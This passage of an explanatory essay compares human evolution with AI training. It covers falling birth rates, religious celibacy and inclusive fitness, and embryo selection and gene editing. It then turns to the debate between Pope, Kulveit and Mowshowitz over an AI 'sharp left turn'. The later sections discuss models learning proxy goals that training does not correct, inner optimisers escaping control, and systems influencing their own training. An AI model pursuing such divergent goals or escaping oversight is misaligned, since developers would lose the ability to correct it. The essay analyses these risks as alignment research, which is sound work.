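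This is good evidence that fictional families influenced real ones, but it is less clear what changed in viewers' minds. In the 2008 version, there was no significant effect on women under 25, but births fell by 8 per cent among women aged 25 to 34 and by 11 per cent among those aged 35 to 44. Women seem to have stopped having children sooner rather than started later. Some may have begun to want a smaller family, while others may already have wanted to stop and now felt this was acceptable.

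### Less contact with relatives

As people hear more from strangers, they may also hear less from their families. Lesley Newson and her colleagues argue that this helps explain falling birth rates. In Colleran's summary of their hypothesis, people encourage relatives to have children slightly more than they encourage anyone else, and doing so tends to raise their own inclusive fitness. In a village where most conversation is between relatives, even this weak bias can keep large families normal. When people move away to study or work, they hear less of this encouragement, and the norm can gradually change.

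Suppose that pressures such as the cost of housing lower the family size people consider ideal by 0.05 children a year. Suppose also that relatives' advice raises it in proportion to their share of people's conversation, by up to 0.1 a year. If 80 per cent of conversation is with relatives, the ideal rises by 0.03 children a year. If only 30 per cent is with relatives, the ideal falls by 0.02 a year, even though their advice is the same.

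Colleran objects that the effects of relatives on fertility vary a great deal, and that relatives often have conflicting interests. For example, a woman who relies on her mother for childcare may be unhappy when her sister has a baby. Contact with relatives also tends to decline as education and wages rise, so its separate effect is hard to measure. And even if the hypothesis is right, relatives may not be trying to spread their genes, since a grandmother may urge her daughter to have another child just because she loves babies.

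### Monks and their brothers

Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2022) argue in *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* that religious celibacy can benefit the celibate's family, although it looks like the clearest case of a cultural practice that lowers fitness. They surveyed 530 households of Amdo Tibetans, who grow crops and herd yaks and sheep in western China. Until recently, many of these families sent a young son to the local monastery for life. They rarely sent the first-born, who usually inherited the household. The researchers wrote in The Conversation that historically up to one boy in seven became a monk.

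Men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were not monks, and about as many as men with no brothers. Men with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as other fathers. Monks don't inherit from their parents, so their brothers have fewer rivals for the family's land and animals. These brothers may also marry sooner, since monks' sisters-in-law had their first child 1.3 years earlier than other women.

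Whether this makes celibacy worthwhile depends on whose inclusive fitness we consider. Suppose that a boy would have had two children, and that his brothers will have three more between them if he becomes a monk. His brothers' children count half as much as his own towards his inclusive fitness, so he gives up two children and gains the equivalent of only 1.5. His parents are equally related to all their grandchildren, so they give up two and gain three. Micheletti and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a fuller model that includes competition with neighbours. Celibacy becomes much more common in the model when parents decide, and the Tibetan boys were typically only seven to ten years old when they entered the monastery. The model also finds that celibacy is worthwhile only if it helps the monk's own brothers, rather than just leaving more opportunities to marry for men in general.

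von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, dispute the finding. If having a monk for a brother multiplies a man's children by 1.75, a family with two sons does worse by sending one away, because two ordinary sons would have 2 units of children between them and the remaining son has only 1.75. A family with three sons would gain, since two sons would have 3.5 units instead of 3. But the government had limited these families to three children since the late 1980s, so few would have had three sons. The comparison of fathers also included men with only one son, who were unlikely to send him to a monastery.

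*Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models*, a reply by Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2023), compared first-born men who had exactly one younger brother. Those whose brother was a monk had 1.59 times as many children as those whose brother wasn't. The researchers argue that this ratio need not reach 2 for the pair to have more children in total, because younger brothers who aren't monks have only 0.45 children on average, compared with 1.08 for first-borns. Two ordinary brothers would then have 1.53 children between them, while a first-born with a monk for a brother would have about 1.72. But the sample included men born as late as 2000 and the survey took place in 2017, so some of the younger brothers probably had few children because they were still young.

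The researchers also repeated the comparison of fathers using only men with at least two sons. Those with a monk for a son had about 14 per cent more grandchildren, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 14 per cent fewer to 51 per cent more. A man with two sons and a daughter could expect a third fewer grandchildren if one son became a monk and nothing made up for his childlessness. The interval excludes a loss that large, so the rest of the family probably makes up for much of it. It is still uncertain whether the family gains overall, and families that sent a son to a monastery may have differed from others in ways the survey missed.

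Evidence from other societies offers some support. *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices* (Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace, 2026) compared 352 societies, 51 of which had some form of lifelong religious celibacy. Celibacy was more common where men had only one wife and, less certainly, where families passed down land. Societies were also more likely to have monks where the groom's family paid for a marriage, and nuns where the bride's family did, as we would expect if parents were trying to reduce harmful competition between their children. Some of these associations are weak, particularly the one for nuns. The researchers treated celibacy as absent if they found no mention of it in ethnographic records, and they didn't measure anyone's fitness.

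These studies give a good reason not to assume that every celibate's evolved desires have failed to serve their genes. If a monk's parents chose his career when he was eight, his celibacy is weak evidence of his own goals, and his parents may have behaved roughly as a fitness maximiser would. The argument is harder to apply to an adult who joins a celibate order against their family's wishes, or whose siblings gain nothing from it.

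### Surnames, heirs and households

Tibetan parents gave different reasons for making a son a monk. Some wanted religious merit, some had promised a sick boy to the monastery if he recovered, and others wanted to keep their land or herd in one piece. None of them needed the concept of inclusive fitness. Before anyone had heard of genes, people who cared about what would remain of them after death could aim to preserve a surname, a line of heirs or a household.

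These goals often led to descendants, but they aren't the same as fitness. Suppose one man has a son who has two sons, while another has four daughters who have two children each. If only sons pass on the surname, the first man's line continues and the second man's ends. But the second man has eight grandchildren, so he has passed on four times as many gene copies. After a surname has passed from father to son for ten generations, the heir gets on average only about a thousandth of his DNA from the founder, who is one of his 1,024 ancestors in that generation.

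Adoption separates the two goals further. Julius Caesar adopted his great-nephew Octavian in his will and left out Caesarion, the boy Cleopatra said was his son. Octavian took Caesar's name and later had Caesarion killed. If Caesarion was Caesar's son, his death badly damaged Caesar's genetic legacy, but Caesar's name became a title for emperors. In Japan, families without a suitable son have long adopted grown men to take over the household. Often the man married a daughter, so the next generation still carried the family's genes, but the household could continue without those genes if he didn't.

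Cannell cited aristocrats' concern with bloodlines as evidence that people come close to wanting fitness. This concern is better evidence that people can want something that lasts for generations. Their culture determines what they want to last, which may be a family name, a farm or a religious order.

Now that people know about genes, they can aim directly at spreading their own, as a few sperm donors may do. Most people who learn about inclusive fitness carry on as before. Others reject it as a goal. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *How the Mind Works* (1997) that he was childless by choice, and that if his genes didn't like it, they could "go jump in the lake".

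### Acting against genes' interests

A gene's "interests" are shorthand for whatever would lead to more copies of it. Dawkins ended the original edition of *The Selfish Gene* by claiming that humans alone can rebel against their genes. He later added that people do so in a small way whenever they use contraception.

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett uses a story to explain how such a rebellion is possible. He imagines someone who wants to spend several centuries frozen and builds a robot to carry and protect the freezer. The builder can't foresee every danger, so the robot must be able to plan and set its own priorities. It might then take up projects that do nothing for the person in the freezer. Similarly, genes led to brains that can deal with unfamiliar situations, and those brains can pursue goals that don't help the genes.

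In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that people should put their own good ahead of spreading their genes when the two conflict. Some reactions, such as a sudden craving or a flash of anger, are fast and automatic, and keep people close to behaviour that helped their ancestors' genes to spread. Slower reasoning lets people ask whether acting on a reaction would be good for them. If someone's craving for sugar is ruining their health, Stanovich thinks it would be irrational to give in just because the craving once helped genes to spread.

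Dennett doubts that anyone can judge all this from the outside, because culture has shaped the mind they judge with. Someone who rejects their genes' interests for a career may have absorbed that ambition as uncritically as their ancestors absorbed a duty to have heirs. Stanovich agrees that people should examine their memes as well as their genes. He compares this to repairing a ship at sea, an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath, in which the sailors can replace any plank but have to stand on the others while they do it.

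Sotala's account of small families suggests a different objection. If people who decide against another child are acting on evolved desires for company, status and rest, then in their "rebellion" some evolved desires are outweighing others. On this view, reflection changes which desires people act on, and perhaps how they pursue them, but it doesn't free people from their evolved desires.

This seems right about where people's motives come from, but it doesn't show that reflection serves their genes. A desire that evolved because it increased fitness can combine with an argument to produce a new aim. Most people feel sympathy for others, and most dislike being inconsistent. Someone with both feelings may conclude that a stranger's life matters as much as a cousin's, and donate a kidney to a person they have never met. Both feelings may well have evolved because they helped ancestors survive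 and reproduce, but by Hamilton's rule the donation lowers the donor's inclusive fitness.

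## What choosing or changing genes does to the link

Someone who stops at one child, or gives a kidney to a stranger, may pass on fewer copies of their genes, but which copies each child gets is still random. Parents can now influence that too. A couple could have six biological children and still choose not to pass on some of the family's alleles.

### Embryo selection and germline editing

Embryo selection requires in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A clinic fertilises several eggs in a laboratory, tests cells from each embryo and implants one that the parents choose. Clinics have tested embryos since the early 1990s, at first to avoid diseases caused by a single gene, such as cystic fibrosis. Newer tests combine the small effects of thousands of alleles into a polygenic score, which estimates traits such as the child's risk of heart disease or adult height. With either kind of test, parents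 choose among embryos they have already made, so every allele in the child still comes from one parent or the other.

Germline editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, and can introduce an allele that neither parent has. If the change reaches the cells that will become the child's own eggs or sperm, the child can pass it on.

Most gene editing in medicine is not inherited. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration approved two gene therapies for sickle cell disease, which treat patients' blood but do not change their eggs or sperm. A patient with two copies of the sickle-cell allele will still pass one to every child. If the treatment lets more patients live long enough to have children, it may make the allele more common than it would otherwise be.

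Companies already sell polygenic embryo selection in the United States. Herasight screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ as well as health risks (Stein, 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*). A competitor, Nucleus Genomics, claims to cover about 2,000 hereditary diseases and to predict traits including body mass index and intelligence (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*).

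The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the professional body for fertility doctors, says clinics should not offer polygenic testing yet. ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) explains how the advertised benefits can mislead. Choosing an embryo by its score might reduce the risk of type 1 diabetes by 35 per cent. But only 0.34 per cent of Americans have the disease, so the risk would fall by 0.12 percentage points, and about 830 couples would have to choose this way to prevent one case.

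British law forbids the practice. Peter Thompson, who runs the UK's fertility regulator, explains in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence* that clinics may test embryos for a serious condition only if there is a particular risk of it, for example when the family is known to carry it. Parents can't avoid this rule by having the analysis done abroad, because a British clinic may not use the results to choose an embryo.

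Germline editing has progressed much less. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that two girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, using CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Other scientists condemned the work as reckless, and he went to prison for three years. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two recent studies that used base editing, a more precise method that changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. Base editing caused less damage to chromosomes in the embryos, but both teams still found unintended edits elsewhere in the genome, and some embryos had the intended edit in only some of their cells.

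At least two American companies, Origin Genomics in New York and Preventive in San Francisco, are nevertheless working towards edited babies. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin is testing its editors on cells from donated embryos and hopes the results will persuade Congress to change the law. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names another start-up with similar ambitions, Bootstrap Bio.

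According to Hunt, the law in 70 countries treats editing of this kind as too dangerous. The American ban is a clause in Congress's spending bills. The research firm Advisory Board (2019) reported that since December 2015 Congress had used this clause to stop the FDA from considering any trial involving embryos with heritable modifications. The House's spending bill for the 2027 financial year has a similar clause, which Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Riders on the Storm Part 1*.

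### Parents' preferences as a cause of genetic change

Natural selection changes the gene pool through differences in how many offspring people have, which the covariance term in Price's equation measures. Gene editing would change the equation's other term, the tendency for children to differ genetically from their parents, by shifting children's genes in whatever direction their parents preferred.

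Suppose that a harmful allele makes up 1 per cent of the copies of a gene in a population, and that everyone has two children whether or not they carry it, so selection does not change the allele's frequency. If parents remove the allele from a fifth of the embryos that inherit it, its frequency falls to 0.8 per cent in one generation. For selection to do the same, carriers would have to have about a fifth fewer children than everyone else.

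People's preferences affected their children's genes long before IVF, because people chose whom to have children with. Choosing an embryo is also much like what Sotala's moth breeder did when he kept the moths that looked right to him. But a breeder has to wait for a useful allele to appear, and when someone marries for height, their children also inherit half of the partner's other alleles. Gene editing could in principle insert one chosen allele and leave the rest unchanged.

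*Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) describes embryo editing as tightening the feedback loop between cultural and biological evolution. Selection needs hundreds of generations to spread a slightly better allele. But if editing were cheap and safe, a fashion that spread as quickly as the one for small families like those in Brazilian soap operas could alter the gene pool within a single generation.

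Selection would continue, though, and could work against the fashion. Suppose, in the simplest case, that each person has one copy of a gene. Parents like a certain variant and add it to a share *u* of the embryos that lack it, but its carriers leave a proportion *c* fewer offspring than other people. If *u* is smaller than *c*, the variant's frequency settles at

*p* = *u* / *c*

If parents add the variant to 1 per cent of the embryos that lack it (*u* = 0.01) and it reduces fitness by 5 per cent (*c* = 0.05), its frequency levels off at 20 per cent. Selection alone would have eliminated it. If parents added it to more than 5 per cent of the embryos that lacked it, everyone would eventually have it, even though it still reduced fitness.

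Undark reports that the physicist Stephen Hsu, who co-founded an embryo-testing company, told a meeting in Berkeley that future historians would see the gathering as part of the moment when "humans seized control of their own evolution as a species". This is an exaggeration, because each couple would control some of the alleles in their own children and nobody would control the total effect. But humans, who are a product of selection, would be changing the genes that selection acts on, for their own reasons. AI researchers worry about a related case, in which a system influences its own training.

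### An acceptance condition for edits

Editing also offers a way to test the goal claim, at least in principle, because an edit can help a child while reducing how much of the parent's genome the child carries. Suppose an edit replaces a share *f* of the variants that a parent would otherwise pass on, and raises the child's expected number of offspring by a proportion *s*. The expected number of the parent's variants among the grandchildren is then multiplied by (1 + *s*)(1 − *f*), so a parent who wanted only to spread their own genes would accept the edit only if

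(1 + *s*)(1 − *f*) > 1

which is the same as *s* > *f* / (1 − *f*).

| Share of the parent's variants replaced (*f*) | Increase in the child's offspring needed to break even (*s*) |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

An edit that replaced 1 per cent of the variants and gave the child 5 per cent more offspring would increase the expected number of copies of the original variants passed on by about 4 per cent, because 1.05 × 0.99 is about 1.04. An edit that replaced half of them would have to more than double the child's expected number of offspring to produce any increase.

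The condition covers only one generation. If the grandchildren also inherited the whole benefit, it would become (1 + *s*)²(1 − *f*) > 1, and an edit that replaced half the variants would need an *s* of only about 0.41. The break-even point is then lower, but it still exists, and a parent who cared only about the child's happiness would have no reason to stop editing at that point.

We can't tell the two kinds of parent apart by whether they want the edits that companies hope to offer, because *f* is tiny. NPR interviewed Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who have given Origin three embryos for research. Nicole has a mutation that causes growths in the digestive system that can turn into cancer, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. The couple have been through several rounds of IVF to find embryos without the mutation, and lost the one pregnancy that resulted. Correcting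 the mutation would change one of the millions of sites where people's genomes differ, so even a very small increase in the child's expected offspring would satisfy the condition. A fitness maximiser would want the edit, and so would a parent who just didn't want their child to have cancer.

The mutation itself would do very badly, since none of its copies would reach the edited child. As with the gene drives described earlier, what is good for one allele can be bad for the rest of the genome. So anyone who says that editing defeats "our genes" has to specify which genes.

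Diseases that strike late in life are more informative. One of the edits in the 2026 experiments targeted PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol. Heart disease mostly kills people after they have had their children, so preventing it would raise *s* very little, apart from the effect of any help healthy grandparents give their grandchildren. A loving parent might still pay a great deal for an edit that would be worth almost nothing to a fitness maximiser.

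Embryo selection, which parents can already use, tests whether they are maximising their fitness. Every embryo carries half of each parent's gene copies, so *f* is zero whichever one they choose. A fitness maximiser would pick the embryo likely to have the most offspring. In Iceland, people with more of the alleles associated with long education had fewer children, so a maximiser who trusted that result would, if anything, choose an embryo with a lower score for education. Companies that offer embryo selection advertise predictions of intelligence, presumably because they expect parents to want a high score.

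A maximiser would also hesitate to reject embryos. Thompson warns that polygenic testing may reduce the chance of having a baby at all, because parents may discard embryos that would have been healthy. Suppose a couple have four embryos, each with a 30 per cent chance of leading to a birth. If they are willing to use all four, they have a 76 per cent chance of at least one child. If they reject two because of their scores, the chance falls to 51 per cent. A couple who accept that loss for a slightly better chance of a clever child are not acting like people who want as many descendants as possible. But they may not have understood the risk, and couples with many embryos lose much less by rejecting some.

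Surveys offer only indirect evidence of how much genetic connection people would give up for a healthier child. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* says that many prospective parents express interest in polygenic selection, and Hunt mentions a four-country survey in which majorities in the UK, the Netherlands and Spain supported some use of genome editing on embryos. A better survey would describe an edit that prevented severe depression without changing the child's expected number of offspring, and ask whether parents would still want it if it replaced a tenth, half or nearly all of their genetic variants in the child.

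The answers would need careful interpretation. Parents who accepted the edit at *f* = 0.5 would be aiming at something other than their genes, but they might still give genetic connection some weight. Parents who refused might fear that the edit would go wrong, or want a child who looked like them. Nicole Ezra told NPR that she wanted "a little me or him running around". That is a wish for a biological child, and a child who took entirely after her husband would satisfy it just as well.

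### Molecules, information and traits

The acceptance condition depends on knowing what counts as passing on a variant. We usually do know, because children inherit DNA, the information in it and the traits it helps to produce together. Gene editing and more speculative technologies could separate the three.

On the molecular reading, success means more DNA with the same sequence. It can't mean preserving the original molecules, because cells copy DNA each time they divide, and the original strands soon make up a negligible part of a child's body. Critics of the analogy with AI argue that selection has never favoured large numbers of DNA molecules as such. An animal could easily make several extra copies of its genome in every cell, but animals generally don't, and human red blood cells get rid of their DNA. A laboratory can copy someone's DNA billions of times overnight without making that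 person any fitter. Extra copies matter to selection only if they end up in new individuals who can reproduce.

These critics conclude that selection acts on inherited traits, regardless of the chemistry that transmits them. They hold that passing on traits to new individuals is the same thing as passing on genes, and that most people want to do this because they want there to be many future people much like themselves.

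The first step is right, but the second proves less than it seems to. Someone who hopes for a future full of people with human bodies and feelings would be satisfied to have no children if everyone else had them. Natural selection depends on differences between individuals, so wanting to preserve traits that nearly all humans share gives no advantage to one person's alleles over another's. The trait reading must also count only inherited traits, because otherwise a stranger who happened to share your sense of humour would count as your descendant.

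On the informational reading, only the inherited sequence matters, whatever material it is in. This reading can give a different answer from both of the others. Different three-letter "words" in DNA can specify the same building block of a protein, so an editor could rewrite thousands of them without changing any of the proteins the body makes. If the body worked exactly as before, the child would lose none of the parent's traits despite losing much of the parent's sequence. In the acceptance condition, *f* would be large if we counted letters but zero if we counted effects.

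The table applies the three readings to several cases. The row about replaced DNA refers to the imaginary treatment described earlier, which swaps a child's DNA for other molecular machinery.

| Case | DNA molecules | Inherited information | Inherited traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit that removes one disease allele | almost all passed on | almost all passed on | all except the disease |
| Child from an unrelated donor's egg, for the woman who raises it | nothing passed on | nothing passed on | nothing passed on, though the child may resemble her |
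| Clone | everything passed on | everything passed on | about as similar as an identical twin |
| Child whose DNA has been replaced | nothing passed on | depends on whether the new machinery keeps the sequence and transmits it | passed on if the child's own children inherit them |
| Uploaded mind | nothing passed on | nothing, unless the file includes the genome | mental traits copied, bodily ones perhaps simulated |

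With donor eggs, it makes no difference which of the three definitions of fitness is used. For the woman who raises the child, *f* is 1 and no value of *s* is large enough. If the donor were her sister, the child would genetically be her niece or nephew and would carry half as many replicas of her genes as a child from her own egg. A fitness maximiser who needed a donor would therefore much prefer a sister's egg to a stranger's. Some women may prefer it too, but those who use a stranger's egg want something that isn't fitness under any of the three definitions.

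A clone would carry all of its parent's gene copies instead of half, so by Hamilton's arithmetic it would count as much as two ordinary children. Nobody seems to regret the ban on human cloning for that reason. This is weak evidence that people don't aim to maximise copies of their genes, since cloning would be dangerous for the child and most people have never considered it.

An uploaded mind is a hypothetical computer simulation of someone's brain. Soares treats people's willingness to see their children uploaded as a sign that they don't care about fitness. Cannell sees no clear failure there. He suggests that if computers stored all the information in our DNA more compactly and ran an enormous number of simulated people, this could be a greater success than anything in biological history, by a measure that counts information.

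Another commenter on Cannell's essay replied, much as Turner did to Soares, that we can't tell from the past which measure to use. A move to computers would score zero if only copies in physical DNA count, but extremely high if accurate simulations count too. Cannell again objected that only the past is evidence, but he accepted that he is somewhat misaligned with the measure that counts DNA molecules, because he hopes people will eventually move beyond biology.

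The informational reading seems the best of the three for biology. The equations for allele frequencies need only a way to tell variants apart and count how many individuals inherit each, so they would work equally well if the variants were in some other molecule. Even on this reading, Cannell's uploads pass the test only because he stipulates that the computers keep the DNA information. Simulating a brain requires a record of its connections, which depend heavily on what the person learned, but not of the genome. Without the DNA information, copying an upload would pass on memories, skills and opinions, which are not genetically inherited. Selection could still operate among such minds, but it would favour whatever led to more copies, which might just be usefulness to the computers' owners.

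## Whether training an AI resembles evolution

Human evolution can serve as a warning about AI only if training resembles natural selection in the ways that left people with goals other than fitness. Both processes work through small changes, favour those that score better on some measure, and can produce a capable system that nobody designed in detail. They differ in most other respects, and AI researchers disagree about which differences matter.

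### What each process changes

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. A large model has billions of them. During training, software runs the network on some examples and calculates a loss, which measures how badly it did. The software then works out how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves every weight in the direction that reduces the loss:

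*w*′ = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *w* is a weight, *L* is the loss and *η* is a small number the developers choose. If raising a weight by 0.01 would raise the loss by 0.02, the slope is 2, and with *η* at 0.001 the weight falls by 0.002. The slopes for all the weights together are the gradient, which gives gradient descent its name. Computing the whole gradient takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once, whereas testing a billion weights one at a time would take a billion runs.

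Natural selection never adjusts the connections in anyone's brain. It changes which alleles are common, and these affect how brains grow and learn.

| | Natural selection | Training a large AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | the genome, which builds a brain that then learns | the network's weights |
| Source of the changes | random mutation and the reshuffling of parents' alleles | a calculated gradient |
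| How often | once a generation | many thousands of times in one training run |
| Who chooses the measure | nobody | the developers |
| Foresight | none | developers can run tests, change the data or go back to an earlier version |

The LessWrong post *natural selection vs gradient descent* questions the usual comparison between the two processes. Natural selection shaped the brain's architecture, starting state and learning rules, while gradient descent is itself a learning rule, chosen by engineers. On this view, gradient descent corresponds to what happens in a brain after birth. The closest match for natural selection would be the field of AI research, whose members try designs and keep the ones that work.

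### How much a genome can specify

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each letter is one of four possibilities, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds about 6.2 billion bits, which is less than a gigabyte. An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons and, on a common estimate, 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. That is over 30,000 synapses for each letter of DNA. It takes about 36 bits to specify which of the 86 billion neurons a synapse leads to, so a full list of connections would need well over 500,000 times the genome's capacity.

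A genome doesn't need to list every detail of a large pattern, because a short rule can produce one. Spiders build webs without being taught, so genes can clearly produce some complicated behaviour. But a genome has no room to specify an adult's goals, such as qualifying as a nurse or paying off a mortgage, and those goals depend on concepts that a brain learns after birth. Genes can build circuits that make sweetness pleasant and burns painful, and the rest is learned. Similarly, people recognise siblings by having lived with them for years, rather than by detecting relatedness itself.

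Training has no such bottleneck, because the software calculates a separate adjustment for every weight. The alignment researcher Quintin Pope calls this white-box optimisation and argues that it controls a system much better than black-box methods do, even if the developers don't know how the system works inside. He seems right that gradient descent can shape behaviour precisely on the training examples. But in the maze where every door was red, a program that aimed for red things had a perfect score, so the gradient would not have corrected it.

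A language model may also already represent kindness when its developers begin to reward it, whereas selection had no compact way to make people want fitness. One critic replied on LessWrong that our ancestors did have a concept very close to fitness, since they knew what grandchildren were. Selection still didn't make the wish for grandchildren outweigh comfort, curiosity and status, so having the right concept isn't enough. But each person's brain forms the concept of a grandchild in its own way, and genes would have needed a way to target it in every brain, while gradient descent can act directly on the weights that represent kindness in one particular model.

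Because of these differences, some people prefer the comparison with a breeder, which Sotala used for another purpose. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding than raw natural selection. A breeder who wants gentle dogs can watch for dogs that are gentle only when someone is looking, and can change the test. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has suggested that if the smartest friendly people carefully bred humans for friendliness, the process would plausibly keep working far beyond present human abilities.

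The differences between AI training and evolution aren't always reassuring, though. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that love and friendship evolved because of features of our ancestors' evolution that gradient descent lacks. Our ancestors had to cooperate and compete with other people to have children, while AI systems imitate text and solve artificial problems. If these conditions were necessary for kindness, then the less training resembles human evolution, the less we should expect kindness to appear without deliberate effort.

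### Pope's account of the human jump

Soares's "sharp left turn" is modelled on the sudden growth of human abilities. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope argues that this growth happened for a reason that doesn't apply to AI.

In most species, he says, what animals learn in their lifetimes is lost when they die, and each generation leaves only a slight change in the gene pool. Humans pass on part of what they learn through culture, so each generation can start from what earlier generations worked out.

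Pope estimates how much this matters. If a brain makes two small learning updates a second for twenty years, it makes about 1.2 billion of them in the time that selection takes one step. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the shared culture, that is still equivalent to about 120,000 updates per generation, so culture would advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The figures are guesses, and a brain update isn't really the same unit as a step of selection. But even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, culture would still advance about 100 times as fast.

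On this account, human abilities grew very fast when culture began to preserve some of what brains learned, and brains themselves did not have to improve suddenly. They had already been learning quickly for millions of years, but nearly all of that learning had been lost.

Developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into a single large training run, and every step of it changes the weights that they keep. They do usually start each new model from scratch, but each one uses much more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, the training of all the earlier models together would add up to only

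1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9

of the training of the new one. Even a perfect way to reuse that earlier work would save about 11 per cent, which is tiny beside a factor of 100,000.

Pope says a developer could get a human-style jump by the same mechanism only by building an inner learner whose own training signal did not include human values, giving it roughly a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and letting it run unsupervised. He compares this to a car company fitting landmines as hubcaps. Researchers have tried training schemes with an inner and an outer loop, but he says that one well-known method used only 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner loop as in the outer, and that later work got about the same results after removing nearly all of the inner loop.

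Pope also objects to the common description of the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment, where a finished system meets new situations. He argues that brains never stop learning. A child who grows up in Seoul is a new brain learning from different experiences, and its behaviour would differ from a forager's even if neither brain ever misapplied what it had learned. This is a good objection to treating the couple with one child as if they had been trained in the Pleistocene and then moved to a city. It works less well for the taste for sugar, where much the same inborn reward operates in both environments but leads to different results.

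Pope thinks very rapid AI progress could still come from AI systems that do AI research or seek out new training data for themselves. He considers the second riskier, because a model's values depend more on its data than on its architecture. But he expects neither to release a backlog like the human one, and he expects both to give developers time to experiment.

### Kulveit's objection that animals have culture too

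Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, replied that this history of evolution is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals pass things to their young in many ways besides genes. They teach and imitate, pass on useful microbes, affect offspring in the womb and leave behind altered surroundings such as beaver dams. Passing on what one has learned is so useful that Kulveit would be surprised if selection had left it unused until humans appeared.

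He emphasises mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it. They make up about 10 per cent of the neurons in two regions of monkey cortex, and he takes this as evidence that monkeys could already copy a great deal from their parents. But monkeys are rather poor imitators, so these neurons don't show that monkeys pass much information from one generation to the next.

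One reader answered that most of Kulveit's other examples transmit little knowledge. A beaver that inherits a dam hasn't learned how to build one. This reader thought Pope's argument would still hold if he claimed only that animals don't keep improving on what earlier generations learned. That weaker claim seems to be enough, because a backlog can build up as long as most learning is lost.

Kulveit's own explanation is that culture became a second process of evolution once ideas began to spread faster than they disappeared. Near that threshold, a small change in how readily ideas spread can have a large effect. If 100 people know a technique and each passes it on to an average of 0.9 new people before dying or forgetting it, only about 12 people know it after twenty rounds, compared with about 670 if the average is 1.1. Once ideas could last, people could discover things like fire, symbolic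 language and trade between specialists, each of which made further discoveries easier.

He also warns against inferring the cause of the jump from the abilities of modern humans. Children today learn far more from adults than young chimpanzees do, but genes and culture have influenced each other for thousands of generations, so this ability may be a result of the jump rather than its cause. Similarly, chihuahuas are much more harmless than wolves, but nobody thinks wolves became chihuahuas because they had an unused capacity for harmlessness.

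If Kulveit is right, Pope can't dismiss the human case as easily, because Pope's conclusion depends on knowing what caused the jump and that AI development lacks that cause. If the cause was a threshold that ideas had to cross, AI systems might cross one too, for example when they become able to build on each other's discoveries without people. Kulveit also doubts that AI training is efficient enough to rule out a backlog. His example was GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which could follow an explanation of something new in one conversation but know nothing about it in the next.

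Another reader noticed that human abilities seem to have jumped at least twice, first when people began to behave in recognisably modern ways and again when enough such people lived together. Pope's account explains the first jump better than the second, because people already had culture before the second. Larger populations could explain the second jump. If so, the number of AI copies that work together may matter as much as how each one learns.

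### Mowshowitz's reply and Pope's answer

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts some of Pope's distinctions but not his conclusion. He argues that if we learned that civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and that people had consciously aimed at genetic fitness, we would surely worry less about a sharp left turn in AI, so the actual history must be a reason to worry more.

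He also thinks Pope's list of conditions is too strict. In his view, it makes no difference whether developers create an inner optimiser deliberately, and one might escape control without a billion times as much optimisation. He doesn't think supervision would necessarily help, because natural selection still acts on cultures, yet people in some of them have very few children. He finds Pope's two routes to rapid progress very similar to culture, because AI systems that improve the training of other AI systems do much the same thing as parents and teachers.

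In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, Pope answered that the list covered only jumps with the same cause as the human one. He agreed that AI could become dangerous in other ways. A sharp left turn, he added, is more than rapid progress, because existing alignment also has to fail at the same time. He explained his view of evidence with conditional probabilities, which we can put into Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(human jump | general tendency) / P(human jump | no general tendency)

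A "general tendency" means that many kinds of optimisation process produce sharp left turns. Suppose you give this idea a 20 per cent chance at first, or odds of 1 to 4, and think a human jump was certain if it is true. If the jump had only a 5 per cent chance otherwise, the odds become 5 to 1, and you should now be 83 per cent confident. Pope thinks the jump was nearly certain either way, because evolution wasted learning. In that case the jump is about equally likely whether or not the idea is true, and you should stay at about 20 per cent.

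Pope calls the imaginary history a nearly impossible world that would contradict almost all his ideas about how optimisation works. Probability theory can show how much he concedes by saying this. Your confidence before seeing the evidence must equal the average of your possible later confidences, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose learning of a steady history would have lowered your confidence from 20 to 5 per cent. The jump should then raise it to 35 per cent if a steady history had a 50 per cent chance beforehand, but only to about 20.2 per cent if it had a 1 per cent chance.

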